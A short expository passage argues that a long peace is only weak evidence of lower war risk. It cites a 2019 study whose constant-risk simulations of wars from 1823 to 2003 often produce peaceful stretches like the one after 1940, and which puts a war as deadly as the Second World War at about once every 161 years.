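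A long peace is also weak evidence that the world has become safer. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) tested whether a fall in risk is needed to explain the scarcity of large wars after 1940. It simulated histories based on wars from 1823 to 2003, holding the risk of war constant, and most contained a period at least as peaceful as the years after 1940. The same model produces a war as deadly as the Second World War about once every 161 years, so eight decades without one would be unremarkable even if the risk had never fallen.
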